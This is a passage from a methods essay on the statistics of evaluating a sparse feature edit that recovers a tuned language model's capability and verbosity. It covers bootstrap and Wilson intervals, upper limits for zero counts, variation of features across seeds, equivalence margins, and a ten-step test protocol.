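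The first and third rows should be mirror images, because the base model and the average vector both pass nothing. They differ by 0.001 at each end because of random error in the resampling. More resamples would reduce that error but wouldn't narrow the interval much. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) states that the number of resamples controls only the precision of the interval's ends, and that the sample size is still the number of prompts.

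Dividing the ends of the first interval by the tuned model's score of 0.377 gives an interval of about 11% to 26% for the share of the gap recovered. This treats the tuned score as exact, although it also comes from 300 prompts. A fuller calculation would recompute the whole fraction in every resample. In this study the result would hardly change, because the standard error of the tuned score is about 7% of its value, compared with 21% for the edited score. If the gap between the base and tuned models were small, the denominator could come close to zero in some resamples, making the interval very wide.

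The same division for length gives 82% to 91% of the base-to-tuned shift. This is far above the range for capability, so the surrogate's much larger effect on length is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. The interval for removing the verbosity features also excludes zero, so the increase in length is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why an interval of [0, 0] is not proof of no effect

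The capability mask could still have an effect even though its interval is [0, 0]. With this mask the model failed all 300 capability prompts, as the base model did, so every difference is zero. Every resample therefore averages zero, however many the experimenter draws.

A mask with a small real effect could easily produce the same data. If it made the model pass a fraction $p$ of such prompts, the chance of no passes in 300 would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that remains plausible:

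$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010$$

The mask could still pass up to about 1% of similar prompts (a one-sided 95% limit). A 1% pass rate would recover less than 3% of the gap, compared with at least 11% for the full surrogate. The mask's failure is therefore a strong result, even though its effect may not be exactly zero. For mathematics alone, where the mask passed none of 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%.

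Uyar describes the result of removing the verbosity features as "recovered capability preserved", again with an interval of [0, 0]. The same 21 prompts must have passed before and after the removal, because if the edit had lost one correct answer and gained another, the average change would still be zero but would vary across resamples. However, 21 successes are a small sample for judging losses. If the removal broke each success with probability $q$, the chance of losing none would be $(1-q)^{21}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 13%. The data are therefore compatible with any loss rate from zero to about one success in eight.

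### Better intervals for small samples and extreme scores

Statistical advice for language model tests has changed since Miller's guide, which recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but not for more complicated estimates, which would include ratios such as the gap recovered.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With few questions, both methods' intervals missed the true accuracy too often. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was much larger with 3 or 10 questions. The normal interval also shrinks to a single point when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

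They recommend two replacements for a single pass rate. The Wilson interval, for $k$ passes on $n$ prompts with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

It behaves roughly as if the experimenter had added two passes and two failures to the data. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. If every pass rate is equally likely before the test, then after $k$ passes in $n$ attempts the pass rate has a Beta$(1 + k,\ 1 + n - k)$ distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

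Applied to Uyar's counts, the methods give:

| Method | 21 passes in 300 | 0 passes in 300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal approximation | 4.1% to 9.9% | 0 to 0 |
| Bootstrap, as Uyar reports it | 4.3% to 9.8% | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 4.6% to 10.5% | 0 to 1.3% |
| Beta distribution | 4.6% to 10.5% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

The choice has little effect on the full surrogate but a large effect on the mask. The upper limits in the last column are slightly above 1% because the intervals are two-sided.

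An experimenter can also fix the bootstrap. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that the normal interval and the basic percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods. Anglin's remedy is to add equal numbers of made-up successes and failures to the sample before resampling. With one of each added to the mask's 300 failures, the interval runs from 0 to about 1%. The method is useful for quantities that have no ready formula, but experimenters should report how much made-up data they chose to add.

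When two models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer to compare them with a Bayesian calculation that accounts for the correlation between their scores. It takes more work than a Wilson interval, but it works even when the models never disagree.

### What resampling prompts leaves out

All these intervals describe how results might change with other prompts of the same kind, with everything else in the experiment held fixed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states that its own bootstrap doesn't cover a different sample of models, datasets or prompt wordings. In Uyar's study, the fixed factors would include the random seed (which sets the surrogate's starting weights and may set the order of its training data), the selection of features, the neutral template, the decoding method, and the pair of models.

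Variation between training runs can be larger than variation between prompts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* describes repeated training runs that differed only in the seed and were scored on the same benchmark. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. If this also held for the surrogate, the total variance would triple, and the interval for capability would widen from about 0.041–0.099 to about 0.020–0.120. The share of the gap recovered could then be anywhere from 5% to 32%. The model and task were different, so this is only an illustration, but Uyar reports no repeated runs that would allow a better estimate.

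*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) measures how often bootstrap intervals contain the true score when the resampling leaves out a source of variation. It tests computer-using AI agents on several scenarios, each with several configurations and repeated attempts. Resampling only the attempts gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%.

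Prompts can also depend on one another. Miller treats questions about the same passage as a cluster, because a model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss all of them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for these clusters made the standard error about three times larger. Uyar's prompts may cluster by template. If the edited model passes one subtraction prompt because it stops cleanly after a number, it may pass most prompts with the same wording. If the prompts do cluster this way, the experimenter should resample whole templates instead of single prompts.

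Random token choice adds another source of variation. When a model samples its answers, Miller recommends asking each question $K$ times and averaging the scores. The variance of the final score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where $x$ is the model's average score on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its repeated answers to that question. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, four answers per question halve the total variance, while unlimited answers remove only two-thirds of it. The rest depends on which questions are in the test. Always taking the most probable token removes the repeated-answer variance too, but it measures the model under a different setting and can move the average score.

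### Features that change with the seed

Changing the seed can change which features an autoencoder learns, which is a particular problem for a small mask. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They paired features one to one between two runs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and output directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

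Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% of about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the TopK rule, which Uyar's surrogate also uses, were less consistent than those with an L1 penalty.

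Features in small dictionaries can match much more often across seeds. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature dictionary with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between two runs by a similar rule. They note that this fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries share more features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features returned almost every time and a smaller group almost never did.

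These rates matter more when a mask needs several specific features. If each feature returns independently, the chance that all five features of a mask reappear in a second run is 0.2% ($0.3^5$) at the lowest rate, 24% at a rate of 0.75, and 71% at 0.933. Uyar's surrogate learns to predict differences instead of rebuilding activations, so none of these rates applies to it directly.

A new run can produce a mask with different features but the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together cover a similar region of activation space in every run, as if each run had divided the same region differently. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Experimenters should therefore compare the effects of masks from different seeds as well as the features they contain.

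*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simple score for the second comparison. With $K$ runs that produce feature sets $\mathcal{F}_1$ to $\mathcal{F}_K$, it is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{average overlap} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_j)$$

Suppose three runs each produce a mask of five features, and the three pairs of masks share 1, 2 and 3 features. The similarities are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is 0.4.

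Random control masks depend on a seed too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random control with eight more seeds on several models. The results spanned about 1 percentage point on OLMo 1B and about 12 on OLMoE. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and describes one as enough when the effect is small. Uyar's random mask had almost no effect, so using only one mask is a minor weakness.

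### A margin for "capability preserved"

An experimenter who finds no difference between two versions may have tested too few prompts. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. The study covers 16 such claims, and none of the researchers who made them had stated in advance how large a difference they would still count as equal.

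The usual remedy is an equivalence test. The experimenter declares a margin $m$ before the test and calls the two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss larger than $m$ and one against a gain larger than $m$. If the true difference is zero, the number of prompts for an 80% chance of success is about

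$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\, p_d}{m^2}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of prompts on which one version passes and the other fails.

The margin has to suit the size of the effect. A margin of 2 percentage points sounds strict, but it is 29% of the 7 points that Uyar's surrogate gained. A margin of 10% of the gain would be 0.7 points. If the two versions disagree on 1% of prompts, about the most that Uyar's data allow, the formula requires

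$$\frac{6.18 \times 0.01}{0.007^2} \approx 1{,}260$$

prompts, about four times as many as Uyar used. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is rough when so few prompts change, so this is a planning figure.

Hu and colleagues' experiment on hesitation words has the same difficulty because one of its tests, AIME25, has only 30 problems. If the versions with and without the hesitation features each answered every problem once and disagreed on 10% of them, the smallest margin with an 80% chance of success would be about 14 points. For MATH500, which has 500 problems, it would be 3.5 points.

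Equal averages can also hide many changed answers. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school-level maths problems. Their accuracies were only 0.58 points apart, but 9.12% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.54% went from wrong to right. Singh therefore recommends reporting the share of changed answers next to the net difference. A mask could similarly keep the score the same while exchanging some abilities for others.

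A claim to have removed verbosity without losing capability needs a confidence interval for each. For example, *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), which shortens a model's reasoning by giving it new tokens, averages five runs per question, tests whether accuracy is equivalent within 2 points, and reports paired intervals for the change in tokens. The experimenter can compute both measures from the same bootstrap resamples. Two 95% intervals may both contain their true values less than 95% of the time. Using 97.5% intervals raises this to at least 95%, if each interval is accurate on its own.

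### A test protocol

The following order would suit a sparse edit of a base model whose tuned version differs in both capability and length.

1. **Write down the claim before training.** State whether tuning lengthens or shortens answers in this pair, how the experiment measures verbosity, and what loss still counts as "capability preserved". A usable claim might be that a mask keeps at least 90% of the surrogate's capability gain and undoes at least half of its effect on length.
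2. **Divide the prompts by template** into training, selection and test sets. Choose the size of the test set from the margin, and include some wordings that appear in neither of the other sets.
3. **Train the surrogate with at least five seeds** and repeat the feature selection for each one. A single surrogate with five different masks would leave out most of the variation between runs.
4. **Choose each mask by its measured effect.** Let the edited base model write answers to the selection prompts, grade them, and freeze one mask per seed.
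5. **Prepare matched baselines.** These include a stopping rule, an average vector with its own calibrated strength, and random masks of the same size. Lamsiyah and colleagues count matched feature selection as part of the stronger evidence for control of a task, so at least one baseline should go through the same search as the real mask, for example with shuffled feature scores.
6. **Run every frozen version on the test prompts**, with the same template, correct end markers and a length limit that few outputs reach. Save the full outputs, and add some unrelated tasks to look for side effects.
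7. **Grade content and form separately.** Record exact match, whether a fixed script finds the right answer, whether the output ended on its own, and its length. If a paid judge does the grading, identical outputs need no score for the comparison, because their difference is zero. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use this to cut judging costs, but still count those prompts in the sample size.
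8. **Resample seeds and templates together.** In each resample, compute the differences in capability and length and the gap recovered. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, so list each seed's result as well. Where every score is zero, report an upper limit from one of the small-sample methods.
9. **Compare the intervals with the original claim.** Credit the edit with added capability only if its score for correct content beats the stopping rule and the interval for that difference excludes zero. Call capability preserved only if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. If an interval crosses the margin, the result is undecided and the test needs more prompts.
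10. **Repeat the test on another model pair** before making a general claim, and publish the score and output for every prompt so that others can apply a different grader or margin.
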